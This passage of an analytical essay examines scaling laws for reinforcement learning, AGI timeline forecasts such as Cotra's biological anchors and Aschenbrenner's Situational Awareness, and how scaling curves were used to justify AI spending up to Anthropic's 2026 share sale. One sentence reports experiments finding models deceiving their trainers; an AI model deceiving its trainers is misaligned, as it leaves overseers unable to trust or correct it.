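*Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes how Meta trained a model with a penalty on thinking time to limit the growth in answer length. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved again as its answers lengthened. So reinforcement learning helps in ways other than lengthening answers. Meta also showed scores rising in a straight line against the logarithm of training steps, including on tasks the model had not trained on. It called these gains predictable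 but did not publish a prediction.

In February 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar claim, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that Anthropic saw the same scaling in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, across a wide variety of tasks. He showed no curves, and Patel had just remarked that there was no public scaling law for reinforcement learning comparable to the one for pretraining. Amodei described scores that rise with the logarithm of training time. This differs from a power law in loss and has to end sooner.

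*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a straight line with an S-curve by extending two training runs to nearly twice the compute used for fitting. The two formulas agreed over the fitted range, so a developer could not have known from that part of either run which one to trust. Beyond that range, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts for mathematics benchmarks held up well, but those for coding and planning were less reliable.

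Reinforcement learning is no longer a small expense for at least some developers. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the company Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, increased reinforcement learning 20-fold for its Composer 1.5 model without changing the pretrained model. Cursor reportedly used more compute for this stage than had gone into pretraining. If so, it has passed the point at which Ord expects further increases to become expensive.

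Other evidence suggests that the spending produced large gains. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from training after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 9% on AIME, and o1 scored 74%. These gains do not settle the argument with Ord, because they include the effect of longer thinking.

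### How the forecasts compare

| Forecast | Quantity | Extrapolation in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, smaller model | success on held-out mathematics problems | 2 times | ceiling within about 1 point |
| Khatri and colleagues, larger model | the same | 2.8 times | close, no figure given |
| *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* | mathematics, coding and planning scores | nearly 2 times | good for mathematics, less reliable elsewhere |

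These forecasts predict something closer to useful ability than loss, but they extrapolate over very small ranges of compute. GPT-4's coding forecast, by comparison, covered a factor of at least 1,000. The forecasts in the table were also published together with their results. Outsiders can check more of Khatri and colleagues' work than they can of o1, because the fitting code was released and the problems came from a public collection, but repeating the largest run would take 100,000 GPU-hours.

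There is even less evidence on how well scaling curves for thinking time predict results. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) extrapolates a curve relating errors on a mathematics competition to answer length, but it uses measurements that another group had already published. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises earlier work on reinforcement learning in general for not testing whether fitted laws predict the results of larger experiments.

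No one appears to have published a numerical forecast, made before training, of a reasoning model's ability across several orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning. The training curve for o1 already covered a roughly 1,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, and o3 extended it by another factor of ten on the same competition. Before training o3, OpenAI could have published the score that o1's curve implied for it, but it presented both curves at o3's launch.

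In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord expected the overall pace of progress to slow slightly that year and appreciably from 2027. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is so far evidence against this, but help from AI may explain much of it and could hide falling returns from compute. Ord had also warned that benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers, which are the tasks that reinforcement learning improves most. He did not specify a benchmark or quantify the slowdown, so people may disagree about whether his forecast came true.

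## Bio anchors and Situational Awareness: putting dates on general ability

Some forecasters have been more specific than Ord, giving dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated about 2050 for a similar milestone, and in 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for 2027. Both relied on scaling laws, but most of the difference between their dates comes from inputs that scaling laws don't provide.

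### From a curve to a date

The idea is older than modern language models. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces it to Hans Moravec, who estimated how many operations the brain performs each second and used that to predict when AGI would arrive. In 1988 he put the date at 2010, and in 1999 he moved it to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach and both predicted the late 2020s.

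Later forecasters ask how much compute it would take to train such a system, and when a developer could afford it. With steady growth, the wait is

years = log(R / C) / log(s × h × a)

R is the compute that the ability requires with today's methods, and C is the compute of today's largest training run. The other three inputs are yearly growth factors: s for spending on the largest run, h for the compute a dollar buys, and a for algorithmic efficiency, which rises when better methods need less compute for the same result. Their product is the yearly growth factor for effective compute.

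A scaling law gives a reason to think that more effective compute will keep lowering the loss. It provides no information about s, h or a, and it doesn't identify what loss amounts to general intelligence, so R has to come from another source.

In an invented example, the requirement R is 10^11 times C and effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, so the wait is 20 years. If R is really ten times larger, the wait grows by less than two years, however long it was to begin with. But if effective compute really grows 10.7 times a year, the wait falls to 11 years, because an error in the growth rate changes the whole wait proportionally.

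Small errors in the growth assumptions also compound when they are in the same direction. If s, h and a are each 20% higher than the forecaster assumed, effective compute grows by a factor of 6.2 a year and the wait drops from 20 years to 14. If two are 20% higher and one is 20% lower, the errors partly cancel and the wait is about 18 years.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much compute had gone into "training" it. According to a summary by Epoch AI, she weighted six possible answers, called biological anchors. The last two columns below are rough calculations that start from GPT-3 in 2020 and assume constant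 growth.

| Anchor | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight | Year at 2.5 times a year | Year at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2031 | 2024 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 2041 | 2028 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2044 | 2029 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2048 | 2031 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 2054 | 2033 |
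| All of evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2064 | 2037 |

(The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.)

The lifetime anchor counts the brain's computation from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor counts the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons, assuming that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and each computed about as much as a nematode worm.

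For the three brain-sized networks, Cotra worked out how many parameters a network with the brain's processing power would normally have, then used a scaling law to estimate how many pieces of training data it would need. She multiplied this number by the horizon, which is how long the model must work before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. A short horizon is up to about 17 minutes of human-speed experience, a medium one up to 12 days, and a long one up to 32 years. The genome anchor uses the same scaling law but takes its number of parameters from the size of the human genome.

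So scaling laws are used in anchors that carry three-quarters of the weight, but only to estimate how much data is needed. The horizons, the weights and the comparison with the brain are all matters of judgement. Under this method, DeepMind's Chinchilla result delays the date of AGI, even though it showed how to reach any given loss with less compute, which ought to bring AGI closer. This is because Cotra fixed the size of the network first, so learning that a network of that size needs more data raises the compute requirement.

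To estimate how much compute developers could afford, she projected that spending would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years or so, and algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. Together, these rates would increase effective compute about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. Her model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She released the work as a draft, and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux".

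### What the retrospective found

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed Cotra's forecast in 2026. It concludes that she came close on spending and the price of compute, did not account for training runs getting longer, and badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%. Effective compute had grown 10.7 times a year, compared with the 3.6 times that the blog says she expected.

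If those figures are right, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. But the 3.6 is doubtful, because it is well above the 2.5 that her assumptions for the years after 2025 imply, and the blog also gives 3.6 for the actual growth of physical compute alone. If 2.5 is correct, her assumptions about physical compute explain more of the shortfall.

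Cotra's mistake about algorithms had two sources. She relied mainly on one study, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 70% a year. She then lowered that rate because researchers can tune their methods to a narrow benchmark but can't do so for a transformative model nobody has built. This adjustment accounts for roughly a third of the error, and the study's estimate accounts for the rest. A later analysis of image classifiers, which Aschenbrenner cites, gives a rate of more than 200% a year, so estimates depend heavily on how researchers measure progress, even for one kind of task.

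Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. A critic writing as Nostalgebraist noted this and argued that a seemingly elaborate model could depend on one or two guesses. Cotra thought the horizon was the largest source of uncertainty, but it turned out to matter less. In the table, going from a short horizon to a long one multiplies the requirement by 100,000 and moves the date by 13 years at the slower growth rate. Going from the slower rate to the faster one moves the date by 17 years for the medium horizon.

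Astral Codex Ten describes two later revisions of Cotra's forecast. In 2023, Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. The blog infers that correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close.

That inference is too generous, because Crox also cut the compute required for full automation about 5,000-fold after estimating that 2024 models could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. By his account, the new growth rates alone moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift depends on the 2.5% figure, which is a judgement.

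The forecast also can't be checked against a true date, because AGI had not arrived when the blog scored it. The blog treats 2030 as confirmation because other forecasters now give similar dates. The growth rates are at least partly measured, so Cotra's can fairly be counted as wrong. Her estimate of the compute required is mostly untested, except for the lifetime anchor, which at the measured rates would have produced transformative AI in 2024.

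One reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had fixed Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had used a correct figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to reach the same answer. The evidence is that in 2022 she moved her median to 2040, in the same direction as opinion around her, and attributed the change more to further thought than to events. The reply was that hardly any other research on algorithmic progress existed in 2020, so she had little room to choose a convenient number. That is a good answer about one input, but the first commenter pointed out that her 2022 revision changed several others.

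Cotra's more recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the predictions about software engineering she had made that January already felt "much too conservative". Forecasters who use methods derived from hers are still moving their dates earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author's median date for when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI ones moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

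### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he bases his forecast on past models rather than on the human brain. He measures how many orders of magnitude effective compute grew from GPT-2 to GPT-4, then asks when it will have grown by that much again.

| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
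|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2, perhaps 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

The forecast extends two trends that each add about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute grows tenfold every year. At that rate, it grows by 4 orders of magnitude in four years, and by almost 5 in the nearly five years from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027.

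He added a third ingredient, "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as training on human feedback, step-by-step reasoning, tools and longer prompts. He thought these gains were about as large as those from compute but admitted they were hard to put on the same scale. His conclusion relied heavily on them, because he expected them to turn a chatbot into something like a remote colleague who could work alone for weeks.

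He gets from these counts to AGI by comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argues that a second jump of the same size could produce a model as good as an expert and able to do the work of an AI researcher.

The scaling laws do not show that the second jump will be as large as the first. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, increasing compute by five orders of magnitude removes about 87% of the excess loss. The next five orders of magnitude remove 87% of what is left, a reduction only about an eighth as large. The smaller reduction may be just as valuable, but that is a judgement about abilities, which Aschenbrenner supports mainly by citing how much earlier models had improved.

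It is also hard to tell how confident he is. At the start of the chapter he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible," and by the end he says "we are on course" for it. He warns that the error bars are large and that a shortage of training text could stall progress, but he gives no probability.

### How the technical forecasts have done

*Situational Awareness* predicted that models would master GPQA, a graduate-level science test, "in the next generation or two". The best score at the time was about 60%, compared with about 80% for experts in the field. The prediction came true. OpenAI's o3-mini roughly matched the experts by early 2025, and the blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) reports a score of 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

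Aschenbrenner's forecast about reasoning was even better. Situational Awareness estimated that models could use only hundreds of tokens of coherent thought, equivalent to a few minutes of human work, and that millions would be equivalent to months. It suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to plan and correct itself. OpenAI announced o1 three months later. The forecast was correct about a specific method, but Aschenbrenner had just left OpenAI and may not have needed public trends to make it. It also relied little on the scaling laws for pretraining. His numerical support came from the board game Hex, where 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute spent on thinking could replace one order of magnitude of training compute.

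His growth rates also look accurate. He assumed that compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow by a factor of about 3.2 a year, and Astral Codex Ten reports 3.6 for compute and 3.0 for algorithms. But he took his rates from Epoch AI, and the later figures also come from Epoch and mostly describe years before he wrote. Greenblatt's guess at the training compute of Claude Mythos Preview is a better test. If it is right, the largest runs had reached about 50 times GPT-4's compute by April 2026, which is on course for 100 to 1,000 times by the end of 2027.

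The most important forecast, that a model will be able to do an AI researcher's job, is not due for another year. In early 2026, Astral Codex Ten estimated that AI could handle tasks that take a human several hours to nearly a day, still well short of weeks. METR's finding that AI help explained most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic makes the forecast look more plausible than it did in 2024, although AI has so far made researchers faster rather than replaced them.

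*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* credits him with several more successes, some of them sound. He expected electricity supply to limit data-centre construction in the United States and natural gas to provide much of the power. By May 2026 manufacturers had sold out of gas turbines through 2027, and Meta had ordered ten gas plants for one site. Others are weaker. One is a market forecast by the chipmaker AMD, which Aschenbrenner only cited and AMD later repeated. Another is his rhetorical question about running a Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates, which was a warning rather than a prediction.

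According to the post, his optimism about safety has held up worst. He had written that deep learning often generalises benignly, and later experiments found models deceiving their trainers. The post calls the strong form of his claim "refuted", but a few bad cases don't contradict what he wrote, because he said "in many situations".

### The political forecasts

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take over the leading AI developers by 2027 or 2028, in a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. He expected Congress to fund it with trillions of dollars and democratic allies to join. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that, as of May 2026, the developers were still separate and competing, Congress had not appropriated the money, and there was no coalition. He also expected restrictions on chip exports to tighten, but they had loosened. The government scrapped one major rule in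 May 2025, and in December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

Some events did move in the direction he forecast. An executive order in November 2025 compared its programme for AI in science to the Manhattan Project, and the Department of Defense signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic. The deadline has not passed, so it is too early to call the political forecast wrong. Its poor record so far doesn't count against the technical forecast, because trends in compute don't show how a government will react to them. Likewise, the success of the GPQA forecast doesn't make the one about Congress more credible.

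### Anthropic's thousandfold forecast

In a footnote to its March 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that, based on trends in cost and spending, the compute used to train the largest models might grow about 1,000-fold over five years, or about fourfold a year. The company estimated that the best models of the time had used 50 times GPT-3's compute, or about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the forecast implies roughly 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP by March 2028.

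So far the forecast looks about right. On that path the largest run would have reached 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP by April 2026, and Greenblatt guessed 10^27 for Mythos Preview. The growth of 3.6 times a year reported in the retrospective would compound to about 600-fold over five years, somewhat less than the forecast. Both comparisons are uncertain because they rest on outside estimates.

The footnote is unusually clear about which part of Anthropic's forecast rests on the scaling laws. If the laws held, Anthropic argued, the extra compute would bring a much larger jump in ability than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The claim that such a jump could reach human level on most tasks rested on what "feels" right to people who knew the systems well, and most of the disagreement inside the company was about this step. Anthropic therefore drew a modest conclusion, a greater than 10% chance of broadly human-level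 AI within a decade. The forecast also left out algorithmic progress. Cotra's error shows how much that can matter, but here the omission makes the forecast more cautious.

### A forecast from public data

In December 2020 Lukas Finnveden made a narrower forecast in the forum post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He used OpenAI's published benchmark scores for the eight GPT-3 models to project how larger models would perform. He pointed out that these projections did not follow directly from the scaling laws.

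To compare benchmarks, he rescaled each one so that guessing scored zero and his own estimate of the best possible score was the maximum. On a test with four options and a ceiling of 95%, for example, guessing gets 25%, so a score of 60% is halfway. The ceiling is a small judgement that readers can see and change.

Finnveden needed no inside information to make his projections, which he published more than a year before Google released PaLM. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* he added PaLM's results to one of his earlier graphs, and in 2023 he added GPT-4's, though OpenAI had reported results on only a few of the same benchmarks. PaLM tested the projections over only a short range, because it used about eight times GPT-3's compute, while GPT-4 used perhaps 65 times as much as GPT-3. The method also can't predict an ability that smaller models show no sign of, such as PaLM's on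 the Word in Context benchmark.

Even perfect forecasts of benchmark scores would not have shown when AGI would arrive. MMLU, a set of exam questions created in 2020, was intended to stand the test of time. Situational Awareness notes that GPT-4 and Gemini were scoring close to 90% within about three years, but Aschenbrenner still thought AGI was three years away.

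## How scaling laws were used to justify spending

An investor deciding whether to fund the next model needs to know what it will cost, how likely it is to work and what customers will pay for it, but not when AGI will arrive. Scaling laws help estimate the cost and the chance of success. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic argued that this was one of the main reasons companies were building ever larger models.

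### The de-risking argument

Ganguli and colleagues wrote that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models. In an ordinary research project, the cost is open-ended and the return is uncertain. A developer with a fitted scaling curve can instead work out how much compute a given loss requires, price that compute and compare the price with the value of the result. This makes development less like trial and error and more like engineering, which Ganguli and colleagues thought would make spending easier to justify inside large institutions.

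The curve also helps developers catch faulty training runs after they have committed the money. If a larger model does no better than a smaller one, the developer knows to look for a fault, such as bad data, failing hardware or rounding errors that matter only at large scale, and can stop the run early to limit the money wasted.

Ganguli and colleagues wrote that a developer can calculate the return only if some economically valuable output improves smoothly with the loss. People who repeat the argument tend to drop this condition. The researchers tested it by giving language models a person's age, gender, occupation and past film ratings, and asking them to predict how that person would rate another film on a scale of 1 to 5. The typical error fell smoothly as the models grew, from 1.06 for the smallest to 0.94 for the largest. The largest model was therefore more accurate than predicting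 every film's average rating, which gave an error of 0.98, but less accurate than the best specialised system, which gave 0.82.

Ganguli and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters, about 4,600 times as many as GPT-3, to match the specialised system. At 20 training tokens per parameter, training that model would take nearly 10^32 FLOP, about 80,000 times Greenblatt's guess for Claude Mythos Preview. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that such a model might not be worth its cost. This example supports their argument better than a success would have, because it shows that companies can also use scaling curves to decide against an investment.

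The claim that developers can calculate the necessary resources "precisely" was too strong. DeepMind's Chinchilla result, published the same year, meant that a developer who budgeted from the 2020 curve could spend more than twice what was needed to reach the predicted loss.

### What a better forecast is worth

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and earns $5 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The expected profit is

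p × V − K

where p is the chance of success, V the payoff and K the cost. If the developer is guessing, and p is 15%, the run loses $0.25 billion on average. If pilot runs and a fitted curve raise p to 60%, it makes $2 billion on average. The better forecast turns a bad bet into a good one without changing anything about the model.

If success would earn only $1.5 billion, a run with a 60% chance of success would lose $0.1 billion on average. The chance of success needed to break even is the cost divided by the payoff (K/V), which is 20% for the larger payoff and 67% for the smaller one.

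"Success" in this example requires the model to reach its predicted loss and customers to want what it can then do. If the chances are 95% and 30%, p is 28.5% and a $5 billion payoff gives an expected profit of $0.43 billion. If the chance that customers want it is only 15%, the run loses money on average even if the model is certain to reach its predicted loss. A scaling law can reduce or at best eliminate the technical risk, but an investor needs evidence from customers to assess the commercial risk.

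The payoff from a training run can also shrink if a rival later releases a similar model, or trains a cheaper one on the first model's answers. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including AI developers who were training their own models on its models' answers, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Those developers may later take sales from Anthropic.

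### The case made to investors, 2019 to 2025

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, six months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws, so it can't have relied on the published curves. Microsoft may have seen early measurements, but in his recorded pitch, Altman argued from scale without giving a formula.

In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, which news outlets put at $10 billion. The scaling curves had been public for three years by then, and GPT-3's performance had been close to what one of them predicted. ChatGPT had also been out for two months, and OpenAI already had GPT-4 internally. Microsoft could judge products as well as forecasts, so we can't tell from the timing how much the forecasts mattered.

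A few months later, Anthropic was raising $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. According to documents that TechCrunch obtained and AIwire (2023) summarised, the company told investors that its models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

This pitch relies on scaling laws for its assumption that more training will make better models. But the two claims that would make an investor rich are about the economy and competitors, which scaling laws don't cover. The claim about competitors has held up poorly so far. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, when many users disliked its recent Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, and then regained the lead with Opus 5.5. Anthropic had described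 a more lasting lead than one that changes hands within months, though the later cycles it had in mind have barely begun.

Altman's short essay *Three Observations*, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog on 9 February 2025, makes the boldest use of scaling laws to defend spending, though it mentions no particular sum. Altman's first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He wrote that "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains", and that the scaling laws behind this hold over many orders of magnitude. His second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and his third is that the value of each further step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. From these he concluded that "we see no reason for exponentially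 increasing investment to stop in the near future".

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 less than three weeks later. The team said its improvement was predictable, but OpenAI soon stopped selling the model to developers.

By that autumn Anthropic was giving investors a different reason. It raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion. In the announcement, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, pointed to "exponential growth in demand" and to investors' confidence in the company's financial performance (GIC, *Anthropic raises 13B Series F at 183B post money valuation*, 2025). In an interview that December, quoted by Fortune (2026), Amodei said he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre, because revenue is black on an income statement and a data centre is red.

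### What the 2026 prospectus rests on

Anthropic published its share prospectus on 26 October 2026. Reporters and analysts describe the business case in it as having three parts: revenue, a steady supply of better models, and automated research.

Anthropic has explicitly linked better models to revenue. In a draft of its IPO filing, described in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, it wrote that new releases bring in usage and revenue, so it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them to stay competitive. In the published version, quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs*, it warned that its success depends largely on continuing to develop "the most advanced and capable AI models".

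Anthropic also suggested a market opportunity of about $40 trillion, its estimate of the economic value that knowledge workers produced worldwide in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. That is the value of the work AI might do, which is far more than Anthropic could charge for doing it.

Mowshowitz thinks the core of the plan is "closing the loop", or having AI models do the research that produces better AI models. He thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. As evidence of progress, the company reported that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. But code output is a poor measure of research, and Anthropic expected progress to speed up far less than productivity.

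A company that must always have the best model, and expects to buy enormous amounts of compute to get it, is still assuming that more compute will keep making models better. But Anthropic's evidence for spending more has changed. In 2023 it had almost no revenue, and a scaling curve was the best support available. In 2026 it could show what customers had paid, which is far better evidence of commercial value than any loss forecast. The expected gains from automated research are less well supported, because nobody has a tested law for how much progress it will bring, and METR gave a wide range even for its effect so far.

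Financial analysts had made a similar shift. In June, PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic on revenue quality, capital efficiency, governance, compute independence and the durability of its position. Revenue quality carried the most weight, and no category measured whether the company could forecast its models' performance.

### The sums now committed

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had together committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to an article The Next Web published that month, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, and includes some items unrelated to AI.

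Anthropic had committed about $895 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). That is about 120 times what it spent on compute in 2025. Mint's list of figures from the prospectus gives a slightly later total of $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030. Most of the large cloud agreements can't be cancelled, and Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined total of at least $250 billion however much computing it uses.

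Anthropic's pledge differs from the bets in the earlier examples because it promises money for several generations of models at once. Scaling laws had been useful to investors in large part because developers could pay for one run at a time and check each model against the curve before anyone spent ten times as much on the next.

### Demand, rivalry and the cost of serving

Some of this spending is for running models rather than training larger ones. The same chips can do both, and customers who use Claude need computing power for every request. Fortune reported that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests that it needed more capacity than it had arranged in advance. If larger models stopped bringing improvements, a company with growing demand for its existing models could still use much of the computing power it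 had ordered.

Competition can justify a training run that would be expected to lose money on its own. In the example with a $1.5 billion payoff and a 60% chance of success, the run loses $0.1 billion on average. If skipping it would lose the company $0.5 billion of existing profit to a competitor, going ahead is $0.4 billion better than staying out. If every developer reasons this way, each can spend sensibly while the industry as a whole loses money. Anthropic's 2023 claim that latecomers would never catch up is an argument of this kind. If true, it raises the cost of staying out, but it is not evidence that the model will make a profit.

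Ganguli and colleagues also named scientific curiosity and prestige as reasons for building large models. A leading model helps a company recruit researchers and sell its other services. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, companies in Israel, China, South Korea, Britain and the United States began announcing models of similar size in quick succession. Scaling laws hardly explain why so many companies wanted their own model, though they would explain why the companies expected such models to work.

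These motives make it hard to say how much of the spending was due to scaling laws. A reasonable guess is that the laws mattered most between 2020 and 2023, when developers had few customers, and that demand has since become the main reason for spending.

### Falling returns and rising costs

The most serious objection to the argument is that each step costs ten times as much as the last and brings a smaller improvement. The scaling laws themselves predict this, since each tenfold increase in compute removes only about a third of the remaining excess loss.

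Altman argues that a model's value grows faster than its intelligence. If each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence, and each unit multiplies the model's value by g, value keeps up with cost only if g is at least 10. In the hypothetical example below, g is 5.

| Cost of the model | Value | Profit | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion | $5.00 |
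| $10 billion | $25 billion | $15 billion | $2.50 |
| $100 billion | $125 billion | $25 billion | $1.25 |
| $1,000 billion | $625 billion | −$375 billion | $0.63 |

Value in this table grows exponentially with intelligence, but the investment still ends in a heavy loss. Both sides of the argument can find support in it. The return per dollar falls from the start, as the critics expect, but the second and third models are well worth building because total profit still rises. The loss comes with the fourth model, and someone who looked only at profit would not see it coming after three successes.

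If value grows faster than exponentially, as Altman claims in his third observation, then g keeps rising and would eventually exceed ten. His conclusion depends almost entirely on this claim, but he offered no measurements to support it. His first observation, by contrast, is based on years of data.

If the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year, as Altman wrote in his second observation, a developer must sell ten times as much use of a model a year later to earn the same revenue from it. Altman expected lower prices to increase use a great deal, and they did, but developers still have little time to earn back the cost of a model before cheaper ones match it.

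### What revenue and losses show

Anthropic's accounts are the best available test. The compute figures for 2023 and 2025 come from Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). Those for the third quarter of 2026 come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Compute cost as share of revenue | Operating result |
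|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | 1,056% | |
| 2024 | about $0.4 billion | | −$3.0 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 160% | −$8.1 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | about half | −$0.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | | −$0.6 billion |

(For the first half of 2026, Huxiu gives 48%, while the spending of almost $9 billion that Mint reports would be about 55%.)

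Revenue per dollar spent on compute was about 9 cents in 2023, 63 cents in 2025 and roughly $2 in early 2026. Between 2023 and 2025, spending on compute grew about 17-fold, while revenue grew more than 100-fold. Financial returns per dollar therefore rose when the critics expected them to fall.

This is strong evidence against the claim that larger models would never find enough customers, but weaker evidence about whether the next step in spending will be profitable. If a company starts with almost no customers, its revenue per dollar spent will rise for a while even if its models don't improve. The compute bill also covers both training and serving models, and the gains came from reinforcement learning and new products such as Claude Code as well as from pretraining. Finally, these figures are averages, and in the invented table the average return is still above a dollar per dollar spent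 just before the step that loses $375 billion.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, from 144% the quarter before, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Mowshowitz nevertheless considers the company profitable, citing an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the quarter and $3.9 billion of cash coming in over the first half of the year. By the ordinary measure, Anthropic lost about $12 billion on its operations between the start of 2024 and September 2026.

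Anthropic's headline net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 has little bearing on any of this. Most of it arose because the company had raised money through notes that convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss.

Anthropic is also a favourable example, because it is the industry's most successful seller of models to businesses. Mint notes that OpenAI's losses deepened in the quarter when Anthropic made its first operating profit, so Anthropic's results don't represent those of every company that bought chips.

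### How investors reacted

Share prices fell sharply around the world in October 2026 as investors began to doubt that the trillions going into data centres and chips would pay off fast enough. Anthropic had just disclosed some of its finances at an investor event, and some investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

The share sale on 18 November still went well. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had set eight days earlier, and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial offering on record. The shares opened the next day at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, then gave up some of the gain. Analysts disagreed about their worth, with Morningstar estimating a fair value of $92 and Melius Research setting a two-year target of $155.

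In *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), investment manager Gavin Ezekowitz said the recent weakness of chip and infrastructure companies might mean the market was moving on from "investment in compute at any cost". Investors might now judge the results of the compute instead. This fits the rest of the evidence, since investors were competing for shares in Anthropic, which sells what computing power produces, in the same weeks that they marked down the companies supplying that power.

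AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately. These purchases are less informative than the rest of the demand, because several of the companies sell Anthropic chips or cloud computing. Some of their money will come back to them as sales, and they have reasons to invest that an ordinary shareholder doesn't.

### Good bets and bets that paid off

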